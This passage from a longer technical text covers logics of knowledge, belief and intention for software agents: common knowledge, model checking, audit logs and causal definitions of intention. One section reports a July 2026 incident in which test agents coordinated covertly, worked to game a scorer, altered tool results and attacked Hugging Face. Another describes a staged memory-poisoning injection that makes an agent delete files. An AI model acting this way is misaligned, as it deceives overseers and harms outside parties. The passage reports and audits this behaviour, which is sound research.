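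Halpern and Moses derive the same result from two facts about knowledge. The first is that when generals following a correct protocol attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A general's decision depends only on what he has seen and heard, so if A attacks, he also attacks in every situation he can't tell apart from the actual one. Because the protocol is correct, B attacks in those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same goes for B. Thus whenever both attack, everyone knows it, and repeating the argument shows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second fact is that where messages may fail to arrive, something can become common knowledge only if it would also have become common knowledge had no message arrived. The generals don't attack if no message arrives, so the attack can never be common knowledge.

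Guaranteed delivery doesn't produce common knowledge if a message can take arbitrarily long, or even if its delivery time is slightly uncertain. In another example from Halpern and Moses, a message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. The sender must wait ε seconds to know that the receiver has it, and each further level of "I know that you know" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. If the message always took exactly ε seconds, they would have common knowledge by then. They could also gain it if they shared a clock and the message included its sending time. Because real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, they can't gain any new common knowledge. This applies even to the children, who may not take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

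### Which joint actions need common knowledge?

Databases and people coordinate all the time, even though this conclusion seems to rule that out. Halpern and Moses explain that only a guarantee of exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and most tasks need less. They define weaker versions of common knowledge in which the agents all come to know something within a fixed interval, eventually, or at the same reading on their own clocks.

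| What the agents must guarantee | What the group needs | When messages can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acts on the combined facts | someone knows | whenever the message gets through |
| All act within ε seconds of one another | ε-common knowledge | everyone receives the broadcast, at times at most ε seconds apart |
| If one acts, all eventually act | eventual common knowledge | delivery is certain, however slow |
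| All act at the same reading on their own clocks | timestamped common knowledge | there are known limits on delay and on the difference between clocks |
| All act at the same instant | common knowledge | there is a shared clock and a known limit on delay |

The first row is enough for an ordinary invoice. The warehouse agent can pay once it knows both facts, and the register agent needn't know that the payment was made. Even this message would be unnecessary if the bank asked each agent to sign for the fact it can see and paid once it had both signatures. The payment would then go out without either agent ever knowing that it was due.

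The case is different if each agent pays half from its own account and half a payment is worse than none. Neither will pay before hearing from the other, because each knows only one of the two facts. When messages can be lost, they can't guarantee that if one pays, the other eventually will, even if they don't have to pay at the same time. Halpern and Moses prove this for the generals. If the agents give up certainty, they can make a half payment less likely by sending each message several times. If each copy has an independent one in ten chance of being lost, sending three reduces the chance that none arrives to one in a thousand. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a half payment would be.

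Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider this safe when no agent will ever receive information that contradicts the assumption. Otherwise, the agents' records may disagree for a short period. In a distributed database, for example, different sites may record the same transaction at slightly different times, and anything that reads two sites in that period can get two different histories.

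### The computational price

Describing several agents also makes automatic reasoning more expensive. A basic task is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, whether any possible-worlds model makes it true at some world. A designer could use this to check that a list of requirements for the agents doesn't contradict itself. Fagin and colleagues give these results in *Reasoning About Knowledge*:

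| Agents described | Difficulty of deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One S5 agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more S5 agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more S5 agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

Deciding whether a formula can be true is no harder for one S5 agent than for ordinary propositional logic without knowledge operators. If a formula about one S5 agent can be true, it can be true in a possible-worlds model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols. With two agents, beliefs about beliefs can alternate between them, and some formulas need exponentially many worlds. An algorithm can still explore these worlds one chain at a time, which limits its memory use. Common knowledge concerns chains of every length, and any algorithm that handles it must take exponential time on some formulas. For one agent, or for several without common knowledge, nobody has found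 a fast method or proved that none exists.

An auditor who already has a table like the one for the invoice avoids most of this, because checking whether a formula is true in a given table is fast, even for common knowledge. The hard part is building the table, which may be enormous.

Planning is harder still. Epistemic planning, the subject of Thomas Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal about knowledge, for example that the warehouse agent knows payment is due while the supplier's agent does not. In 2011, Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed that the general problem is undecidable for several agents, which means no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. Such a program is possible when there is only one agent.

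When there are several agents, each private message, like the email about the missing goods, can add worlds that differ in what the agents believe about one another. The growing structure can simulate the memory of any computer, so deciding whether a plan exists is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This doesn't happen with one agent, because worlds that agree on the facts can be merged, leaving only finitely many possible situations. Logicians are still working on the case of several agents, as *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) shows. The problem becomes decidable if we limit the length of the plan or allow only public announcements, which never add worlds. Both restrictions exclude some plans that real agents could carry out.

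### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber-security test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents built on language models. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

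The agents combined information that they had held separately. One suggested how the test generated its correct answers, and another later checked the suggestion against a real answer and confirmed it on the board. Some agents left scripts that posted details of the scoring process after they had stopped running, so other agents could learn something that the agent who left the script never would. This is good evidence of fact discovery. The transcripts show that particular agents knew particular facts, but not that all 1,200 agents knew any one of them.

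Some of what they shared was false. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to get a passing score anyway. From a paper about the test, they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. The agents' sets of possible worlds therefore left out the actual one, and combining those sets couldn't restore it. We can define common belief with the same chains as common knowledge, but using belief relations, and the definition doesn't require a common belief to be true.

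This false belief helps explain the joint action. METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 were following a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

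Joint action by 700 agents doesn't show that they had common knowledge of a plan. They joined over several hours and took on different parts of the work, and an agent could do its part after reading a few messages. Some agents coordinated others. One sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others. In this kind of delegation, the receiver must know its task, and the sender may need to know that the receiver accepted it, but they don't need every level of knowledge about each other's knowledge that common knowledge requires.

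The board also differed from a public announcement. Halpern and Moses point out that distributed and common knowledge are the same when agents' knowledge depends only on a memory they all share. These agents' knowledge didn't depend only on the board, because each had its own context and read the board at its own times. On 9 July, for example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea. Within minutes it tried to answer a peer through a mailbox that the peer had never created. It acted as if its new convention were already common knowledge, when at most a few agents could have read about it.

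Agents also had rules for objecting to one another's plans, using words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, a file that a team depended on had disappeared, and the agent responsible for it wasn't responding. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded a replacement. The responsible agent later returned and thanked the teammate. But the lack of a veto didn't show that the others had read the announcement and agreed. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a riskier proposal. Such a rule lets agents act without waiting for confirmation, but someone who would have objected may not see the message in time.

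Even a sender's identity was uncertain, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action. Several agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A reader who verifies a signature knows which key signed the message. If the reader posts that it has done so, those who see the post know that the reader knows. Each such reply adds another level of knowledge, as the generals' messages did. METR also found an agent that seemed to trust a signature without checking it.

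The agents may have had common knowledge that didn't depend on messages. Halpern and Moses mention that members of a community can share such knowledge, as licensed drivers do about red lights. METR suggests that agents understood one another's very short messages because they were instances of the same or similar language models working on similar tasks. But to have common knowledge, the agents would also have to know that they were alike in this way, and two instances with the same weights don't necessarily believe the same things.

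For particular agents and messages, the record supports claims about who knew something, and sometimes about who knew that someone else knew it. It is often impossible to determine how many further levels of such knowledge there were. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the agents also communicated elsewhere. METR had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, so it can be uncertain whether one agent read a message before another acted on it. Agents had altered tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small tests. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and it says they were often unreliable.

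Some agents lost information they had already shared. When an agent's working environment was reset, its memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. So an auditor who finds a message an agent wrote on Thursday can't assume that the agent still had that information when it acted on Friday.

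## How can a system whose beliefs are written down be audited?

An auditor can more easily establish what an agent believed on Friday if the agent's program stores its beliefs as data. Suppose the payment agent does this, with a belief base and a list of current intentions. The auditor will want to know what the agent believed when it paid an invoice. The auditor may also ask whether the agent could ever pay without believing that the goods had arrived, and whether it could still intend to pay after losing that belief.

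To write these questions as formulas, let DOES pay be true at the moment the agent pays, and let I pay mean that it intends to pay. ALWAYS φ means that φ is true now and at every later moment of the run.

| Question | Formula | Where the auditor evaluates it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent believe when it paid? | Ba, Bg | at the moment of payment in one past run |
| Could it pay without believing that the goods arrived? | ALWAYS(DOES pay → Bg) | in every possible run |
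| Could it keep the intention after losing that belief? | ALWAYS(I pay → Bg) | in every possible run |

A good record of the run is enough for the first row. The other two rows cover everything the program could do, including sequences of messages it has never received.

Small changes to a formula can make it useless. To give the agent time to react, an auditor might write ALWAYS(¬Bg → EVENTUALLY ¬I pay), which requires an agent without the belief to drop the intention sooner or later. But an agent that pays for missing goods on Friday, and then drops the intention because it has paid, satisfies this formula. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, every agent satisfies it, because no agent keeps an intention forever.

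### Checking a description of the system

Testing the agent on a thousand invoices could miss a sequence of messages that makes it fail. Model checking examines every possible run of the system as described, and either confirms that the formula holds or produces a run that violates it.

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) presents a model checker for interpreted systems, in which an agent knows whatever is true at every reachable global state where it has the same local state as it has now. The user describes the system in the language ISPL. For each agent, the description gives the possible local states, the actions, a protocol listing the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for how the local state changes once all the agents have acted. The environment counts as one of the agents. The user then adds the initial states and the formulas to check.

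Suppose a careless programmer lets the payment agent pay whenever the register shows an approval. The agent's local state consists of the register entry and whether it has paid. The initial states are the four worlds of the invoice table, w1 to w4. The manager approved the invoice in w1 and w2, so there are two more reachable states, p1 and p2, in which the agent has paid. We want to check ALWAYS(paid → Kg), which says that once the agent has paid, it knows that the goods arrived. The procedure works outwards from the smallest part of the formula:

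1. Find the states where g is false. These are w2, w4 and p2.
2. Add every state that shares the agent's local state with one of them. This adds w1, w3 and p1, so Kg is false at all six states.
3. Find the states where "paid → Kg" is true. These are w1 to w4, where the agent has not paid.
4. Remove every state from which some run leads to p1 or p2. This leaves w3 and w4.
5. Compare the result with the initial states. Since w1 and w2 are missing, the formula fails, and the run from w1 to p1 is a counterexample.

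The goods arrived in that run, so the agent paid correctly but by luck. If the agent phones the warehouse first and pays only when the answer is yes, there are nine reachable states. It has paid in only one of them, and the goods have arrived in that state, so the formula holds. But if the ISPL description also allows the warehouse to give a wrong answer, the formula fails again, because the agent can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

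MCMAS can also check what agents are able to bring about, for example whether a supplier can obtain payment for missing goods whatever the others do. Lomuscio and colleagues distinguish two readings of the formulas that express such abilities. Under one, an agent may act differently in two global states that it can't tell apart. This amounts to guessing correctly, much as someone who can dial any combination on a safe could open it without knowing the right one. The "uniform" reading requires the agent to act the same way in both states.

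The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so thirty yes-or-no variables allow more than a billion combinations. MCMAS therefore stores sets of states as decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests. *Logic Column 19* (2007) explains that the tool builds one diagram for the reachable states and then another for the states that satisfy the formula. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, such techniques have made it possible to check systems with 10²⁵ or more states. *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020) says that MCMAS's compulsory environment agent makes large descriptions awkward to write, and that translating an ISPL program into its states takes a long time.

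Engineers have used the tool on real designs. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) translates the decision system of an uncrewed vessel into ISPL, with separate agents for parts such as its communications and fault detector. The check covers only the ISPL description, so the vessel's software may still fail if it differs from that description.

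### Checking the program itself

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a checker, AJPF, that runs the agent's actual program to avoid that gap. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which executes a Java program in a special virtual machine that can return to an earlier choice and try another branch. AJPF works with several languages for agents that have beliefs, goals and intentions, and most of the published examples use one called Gwendolen.

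A Gwendolen agent starts with a set of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of plans. Each plan specifies a triggering event, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals) and the steps to carry out. Each step can also have a guard. In a reasoning cycle, the agent takes in new information, selects an intention and works on the next step of that intention.

In AJPF, Bg is true if the agent's own procedure can derive g from its belief base and rules. This notion of belief, like Konolige's, lies between explicit and implicit belief. The agent intends something if it has that goal and has selected a plan for it. AJPF can't check beliefs about beliefs, so an auditor would need a different tool to find out what the register agent believes about the warehouse agent's beliefs.

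The check then proceeds as follows:

1. AJPF builds an automaton that recognises runs violating the formula.
2. It runs the agents for a reasoning cycle and compares their beliefs, goals, intentions and actions with the automaton.
3. When it reaches a state it has met before, or the program ends, it goes back to the last choice with an untried branch.
4. It stops when it finds a violating run or has no branches left. In the second case, the formula is true of every run.

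Three versions of the payment program each select their plan on Monday, when the agent believes that the goods arrived, and should pay on Friday. On Tuesday the agent loses that belief.

| Where the program tests for g | Can it pay without believing g? | Can it keep the intention without believing g? |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it selects the plan | yes | yes |
| Again just before it pays | no | yes |
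| Again before it pays, with a further plan that drops the goal when the belief goes | no | only until the further plan has run |

In the second version, the agent's default rules leave the intention unchanged while the guard on the payment is false, so the agent leaves the invoice unpaid but still intends to pay it. It would pay as soon as it regained the belief, perhaps long after somebody had cancelled the order. In the third version, the agent may take an extra reasoning cycle to drop the goal. If it does, the formula ALWAYS(I pay → Bg) fails, and the auditor has to decide whether the short delay matters.

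An auditor also has to know how the checker defines its operators and when it checks formulas. AJPF's action operator stays true until some agent next changes the environment. If the payment agent correctly believes that the goods arrived, pays, and then learns that someone has stolen them from the warehouse, the operator may still be true when the agent drops that belief. If a formula used this operator in place of DOES pay, the checker would then report a violation that never happened. AJPF also generally checks formulas only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it can miss a state that lasts for only part of a cycle.

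One of the systems that Dennis and colleagues verified has two simulated robots on Mars that clear two pieces of garbage from a grid of 25 squares. The first robot finds the garbage and carries it to the second, which burns it. The verified formula is true if the first robot will at some point intend to continue its check while believing that it is checking the squares. The same formula had been checked with two other tools in earlier work.

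| Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, after translating the agents into its input language | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Java PathFinder, after a similar translation | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF needed less than a tenth as many states as Spin but took about 500 times as long, because each step from one state to the next executes many Java instructions. However, it can check programs in different agent languages without a separate translation for each. In a smaller example, where three agents bid to carry out one task, the checks took between 79 and 294 states, depending on the formula. The number of states grew exponentially as Dennis and colleagues added agents. Faster computers would shorten these 2011 times but wouldn't change how the number of states grows.

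### What a successful check proves

Even if AJPF confirms ALWAYS(DOES pay → Bg), the agent may pay for goods that never arrived, because a stale copy of the warehouse log can make it believe g. AJPF will have examined such runs and passed them, since the agent does believe g when it pays.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) choose to limit their guarantees to the agent's decisions, leaving out the effects of those decisions. They prove that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. One reason for this limit is that a proof about the real world would rely on many assumptions hidden inside a description of it, where users and even modellers might not notice them.

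The requirement is written as ALWAYS B¬bad but explained in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is a different condition. Let "bad" mean that the agent has paid for missing goods, and suppose it pays without any information about the delivery. It then has no belief either way about whether something bad has happened, so it satisfies the requirement in words but violates the formula, which requires it to believe that nothing bad has happened. The formula is better for an auditor, because an agent could satisfy the requirement in words by never checking the delivery.

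The checker doesn't need a description of the warehouse because it gives the agent every combination of inputs its program can receive, however unlikely. Ten yes-or-no inputs produce 1,024 combinations in each reasoning cycle, so the number of states grows quickly. The user can reduce it by stating an assumption, for example that the agent never receives information that the same goods are both present and missing.

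The usual way to get from beliefs to facts is to examine the agent's sources of information separately and combine the results:

1. ALWAYS(DOES pay → Bg), from checking the agent's program.
2. ALWAYS(Bg → g), from examining the log and the connection to it.
3. Therefore ALWAYS(DOES pay → g).

The second line is formula T for the proposition g. An engineer has to establish it, perhaps by showing that every correction reaches the copy before the agent can read it. If the program passed the check and the agent still pays for missing goods, the auditor knows the second line was false. The method separates the two tasks but doesn't make the second one easy, especially when the information comes from a camera or a radiation sensor.

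*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies this division to robots for places such as nuclear waste stores. An agent with explicit beliefs and plans makes the high-level decisions, and neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as classifying images. The agent and a component called the Explainer receive all the system's information. The Explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan those beliefs triggered and why. Engineers can check the agent with AJPF before the robot starts work.

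In their example, a rover patrols a store of steel drums and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. On the way from A to B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can report the belief about the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and can show an image of what the rover detected. The image lets the operator judge whether the belief was true. If the "obstacle" was a shadow, the explanation still describes the decision correctly, and the fault is in the image classifier.

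An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a particular waypoint. The Explainer then has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and reports that the waypoint is too close to a drum. The answer shows how the agent would decide with its current map, whereas a model check covers the other maps it could have. Luckcuck and colleagues present only a design and leave building it to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well it performs.

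### Monitoring a run and keeping a log

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a single run while the agent is working. It doesn't have to explore other runs, so it can handle systems that are too large to model check. It can report a violation of ALWAYS(DOES pay → Bg) as soon as one happens, but it can't prove from a run without violations that the next payment will be correct. It can confirm a formula such as "the rover eventually believes that it has reached its goal" once the belief appears, but it can't refute the formula while the run continues.

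Monitoring can also test the assumption that model checking does not verify. Staff can take a random sample of the invoices that the agent is about to pay, check whether the goods are in the warehouse, and estimate how often Bg is true but g is false. A monitor between the agent and the bank could hold a payment until someone has checked.

Belief is easier to monitor than knowledge. The monitor can read from the belief base whether the agent believes g (Bg), but whether the agent knows g (Kg) also depends on global states that didn't occur in this run. A tool such as MCMAS would have to compute beforehand the local states in which the agent knows g, so that the monitor could look up the current one.

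What a log has to contain depends on how the agent makes decisions. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) describes a restricted type of agent that decides using only its current beliefs. A log of those beliefs at each decision, together with the agent's program, is enough to audit it. The restriction also lets engineers represent the agent's decisions as a chain of states with fixed probabilities. If they can represent the environment and the human operator in the same way, a checker can calculate how likely an outcome is.

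More things can affect a Gwendolen agent's decisions, including intentions it has already formed and messages it has not yet processed. To reconstruct its beliefs and its reasons for acting, an auditor needs at least the following:

| What the log records | What the auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| The version of the program, with its plans and inference rules | what the agent could derive from its stored beliefs |
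| The initial belief base and every later addition and removal, in order with the actions | whether the agent still had a belief when it acted |
| The reading or message behind each belief | whether a false belief came from bad data or from a misreading of good data |
| The plan selected, its guards and the event that triggered it | which beliefs the decision depended on |
| Each action and its result | whether the agent failed to pay or the bank rejected the payment |

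An audit log needs to record when beliefs are removed as well as when they are added. Under one of the standard rules that Dennis and colleagues supply for agent languages, an agent deletes any belief that came from perception as soon as it stops perceiving the fact. Suppose the payment agent reads "goods received" at 10:00, the entry disappears at 10:01, and the agent pays at 10:02. An auditor with a log of additions alone could wrongly conclude that the agent still believed the goods had been received when it paid. Messages need a separate record too, because the agent's inbox may keep them only until the agent has processed them.

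A system can store less by recording only its initial state and all its inputs, then rerunning the program to recover its beliefs. This works only if the program makes the same choices the second time, so the log must also include any random choices and the order in which the inputs arrived.

### When a language model supplies the beliefs

So far, a programmer has written the rules that turn a reading into a belief. If suppliers confirm deliveries in ordinary emails, the payment agent may need a language model to interpret them. *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (Sulc and Hellert, 2025) uses a language model this way to find faults in a simulated particle accelerator. Each agent represents its beliefs as a possible-worlds model, in which one world might be normal operation and another a cooling fault.

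When a sensor gives an unusual reading, the program asks a language model which subsystem is at fault and lists the permitted answers, such as "Cooling" or "Klystron" (an amplifier that supplies radio-frequency power). A fixed table converts the answer into a proposition. Before accepting the proposition, the program tests it against rules that experts have written in modal logic. If the proposition is that one part affected another, the program also looks up whether the two are physically connected. If the proposition passes, the program updates the possible-worlds model by removing the worlds that the proposition rules out.

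The system found the right cause in all three test scenarios, but these scenarios hardly tested the logic. In the klystron failure scenario, the language model proposed the correct cause, so there was nothing for the rules to reject. Another scenario added an unrelated vacuum fault to mislead the system. That fault was too small for the vacuum agent to report, so the rule meant to handle it was never applied. Sulc and Hellert report no case in which a rule corrected the language model.

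The rules also don't always express what their authors intended. One of them is:

□(klystron fault reported → power fault reported)

Sulc and Hellert say that the formula would rule out a theory that reverses cause and effect. But when both faults have been reported, the formula is true whichever one caused the other. Excluding the reversed theory would require a proposition about causes. Another rule, meant to distinguish cooling faults from klystron faults, prohibits reporting both. This would prevent the system from accepting both reports if both parts failed at once.

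If the program works as described, every accepted belief comes from the fixed vocabulary and is consistent with the rules. The language model can still choose the wrong item from the list. If it classifies a vacuum problem as a cooling fault and no rule or wiring plan contradicts it, the error enters the agent's beliefs. Similarly, AJPF could still prove that the payment agent pays only if g is in its belief base, but g would be there because a language model had read an email as confirming the delivery, and that reading could be wrong.

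### Does a tool's answer count as an observation?

The log of such an agent might list g as the result of a tool called "delivery check", which looks as reliable as a query to the warehouse database. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common ways of building agents encourage this confusion. They define a statement's warrant as the observations that support it and the rules of inference that connect it to them. A processing step increases the warrant only if it adds an observation or a rule that someone has independently shown to be correct. "Semantic laundering" occurs when the system treats a weakly supported statement as well supported after it passes through a tool, although no step has increased its warrant.

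They divide tools into three classes. An observer reads the state of the world, as a database query or a sensor does. A computation transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting them. A generator produces new statements, and every language model is a generator. Only the results of observers and computations may count as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar's main theorem assumes an architecture with three features: it treats statements from the agent and from tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and it lets statements from language models affect how firmly the system may assert something. Suppose the payment agent's language model writes that the goods arrived and sends this claim to an "expert" tool, which is another language model and agrees. The system records the agreement as an observation and uses it as grounds for asserting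 the original claim more firmly. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such an architecture and that a better language model wouldn't remove it.

The proof shows that the architecture can't prevent this pattern. It doesn't show that every decision is circular, since an agent that only queries databases would satisfy the same assumptions without any circularity. The argument also depends on not counting a language model's reliability as a reason to believe it. Suppose the "delivery check" has classified 10,000 emails and staff have found that it was right about 99% of them. Most people would treat its next answer as evidence, just as they trust a thermometer that somebody has tested. Romanchuk and Bondar would still call the answer's warrant weak, because they require validated rules that connect it to observations, however good the generator is. Their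 paper contains no experiments to show how often laundering leads to wrong decisions.

The objection doesn't affect their point about audits. If the log records only that the expert tool recommended payment, the auditor can't trace the decision back to anything somebody observed. Labelling the tools correctly and keeping generators' results out of the observations solves this part of the problem, because no language model's statement then counts as an observation. The observations may still be false, since the result of a query to the stale log would still count as one. The agent's own language model must also interpret the observations and decide what to do, and a generator's statement that remains in its context may influence it, whatever the label.

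### Tracing a decision through a graph

Labels on individual tools don't show how a statement passed through the system before it affected an action. To trace that path, *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, a graph named after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. One layer contains what the agent has available, such as its language model, tools, instructions and long-term memory. The other contains what happened in a run: inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and the observations that followed. Edges connect these items, for example when an agent reads a memory into its context or calls a tool. Attributes record facts such as where an item came from and whether a user confirmed an action.

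An audit rule specifies where in the graph to start, what to look for when tracing back to the source, what to look for when tracing forward to the effects, and which conditions together count as a violation. Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules for a published list of security risks. They built the graph with a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent system they ran with GPT-5, and staged four attacks.

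In one attack, an outside message gives the agent a command to delete its working files, disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent stores it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and runs the command. An ordinary log of the later session would show a deletion with no obvious cause. The audit traces the deletion back through the agent's reasoning and context to the stored memory, and then to the outside message in the earlier session. The payment agent's stale log could be traced the same way, from the payment to the memory and then to the day somebody saved the copy.

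Li and colleagues report that the audit reconstructed all four attacks, which they had staged themselves and chosen to cover the ten risks in the rules. They give no rate of false alarms on harmless runs. The results show that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how reliably it would detect unfamiliar ones.

If the graph is complete, a search will find every path that matches a rule's structure. Completeness depends on how much of the agent's activity the plugin can record, and Li and colleagues assume that the recording is faithful and tamper-proof. An auditor would have to verify this, since some agents in the July 2026 incident altered tool results. Some of the conditions, such as whether a goal has drifted away from the user's request, also require a judgement about meaning that can't be made from the graph's structure alone.

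Li and colleagues don't claim to prove that the language model's reasoning is correct. The graph takes its reasoning from what the system recorded, and an edge from context to decision doesn't show how much each part of the context contributed. If the payment agent's context contained both the stale log and a warning about it, the graph would show both, but it wouldn't show whether the language model had overlooked the warning or disbelieved it.

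## How can belief and intention be defined for a trained system?

A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and no programmer has labelled any of them "the goods arrived" or "pay the supplier", so it has no belief base for an auditor to read. We can instead define its beliefs and intentions by how its behaviour would change if its situation changed. To find out whether the payment agent pays in order to settle an invoice, we can arrange for someone else to settle it and see whether the agent still pays.

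This needs a description of what affects what, such as a causal model. A causal model specifies what the warehouse log would have shown if the goods had not arrived, while a possible-worlds model only lists combinations of facts.

### Causal influence models

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses structural causal influence models, which are diagrams with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables describe what the agent chooses, and utility variables measure how good the result is for the agent. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding.

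| Variable | Kind | What it records | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | chance | whether the goods arrived | none |
| L | chance | what the agent's copy of the log lists | G |
| D | decision | whether the agent pays or holds | L |
| S | chance | whether the supplier has the money | D |
| B | chance | whether the budget is empty | D |
| U | utility | how good the result is for the agent | G, S, D |

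Every variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random factor outside the diagram. A setting fixes the values of all these random factors. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for everything the agent might observe. Together, a setting and a policy fix the value of every variable and so determine a possible world. The agent's uncertainty is represented as a probability for each setting, whereas the earlier logics represented only which worlds the agent had not ruled out.

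An intervention replaces a variable's function and leaves the other functions unchanged. If we set the log to list the goods as received whatever happens in the warehouse, the agent may decide differently, but the change doesn't cause any goods to arrive, because the arrow runs from G to L.

Ward and colleagues represent an agent as a map from interventions to policies, which they call a policy oracle. For the payment agent, the map includes what the agent would do if the log stopped updating, or if another department took over paying suppliers. An agent is robustly optimal if it follows the best policy under every intervention. The payment agent would not meet this standard if it kept trusting the log after learning that the log had stopped updating.

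### The definition of intention

The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose. Ward and colleagues need a longer definition because an agent can have several reasons for one action and can influence an outcome in some settings but not in others.

Let π be the agent's policy, and let REF(π) be a set of policies it could have followed instead. Let **O** be a set of variables. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of **O** in setting e if three conditions hold:

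1. There is a set of variables **Y** that includes **O**, and for each Y in **Y** a set of settings w^Y, such that e belongs to w^O for every O in **O**.
2. There is an alternative policy π′ in REF(π) such that E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU_(**Y**π|W)].
3. No proper subset of **Y**, or of any w^Y, satisfies this inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the total utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if each variable in **Y** still took the value it has under π, in the settings listed for it in W. If the alternative is then at least as good, these outcomes were the agent's reason for choosing π. The third condition removes everything that wasn't needed to make the alternative as good.

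Suppose the payment agent is certain that the goods arrived. It gains 10 points if the supplier has the money and loses 1 point in bank fees if it pays. Paying also empties the budget, but this doesn't affect the agent's score. Paying is therefore worth 9 points.

| What we guarantee even if the agent holds | Value of holding | Is holding at least as good as paying? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
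| the supplier has the money | 10 | yes |
| the budget is empty | 0 | no |
| both | 10 | yes, but the first guarantee was enough |

The agent intends the supplier to have the money and does not intend to empty the budget. The result would be different for a department that must spend its allocation by year end. If an empty budget is worth another 5 points to the department, paying is worth 14. Holding is worth 10 if we guarantee only the money, 5 if we guarantee only the empty budget, and 15 if we guarantee both. Holding is worth more than paying only if we guarantee both outcomes, so the smallest sufficient set contains both, and the department intends both.

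The settings matter when the outcome might happen anyway. For example, the finance department might settle the invoice itself in one case out of five, and the agent can't see this before it decides. If the supplier were guaranteed the money in the other four cases, holding the payment would be better than making it. The agent intentionally causes the supplier to have the money in those four cases, but not in the fifth, where its payment made no difference. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision is always an actual cause of what it intentionally causes, according to the agent's own causal model.

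Condition 3 can also remove too much. Suppose that the bank sends 5% of payments through a backup system that works equally well and that the agent can't detect. If we guarantee the supplier's money only in the other 95% of cases, holding is worth 9.5 points, more than the 9 for paying. The remaining 5% are therefore never part of a smallest sufficient set, so the agent does not count as intentionally paying suppliers through the backup system. This happens only because paying incurs a fee. An extended version of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) lists requirements that Hal Ashton proposed for definitions of intent in algorithms, including that an intended result need not be likely. The definition meets this requirement for someone who buys a lottery ticket to win its only prize, but not for the backup payments.

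### Means, side effects and the choice of variables

The causal definition can separate necessary means from foreseen side effects by their place in the diagram. If the agent must log in before it can pay, logging in lies on a path from its decision through the payment to its utility. If the agent were guaranteed to be logged in already, paying without logging in would be just as good, so it intends to log in. The empty budget is a side effect because no path leads from it to the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes on a path from its decision to its utility, and that for any outcome on such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend it.

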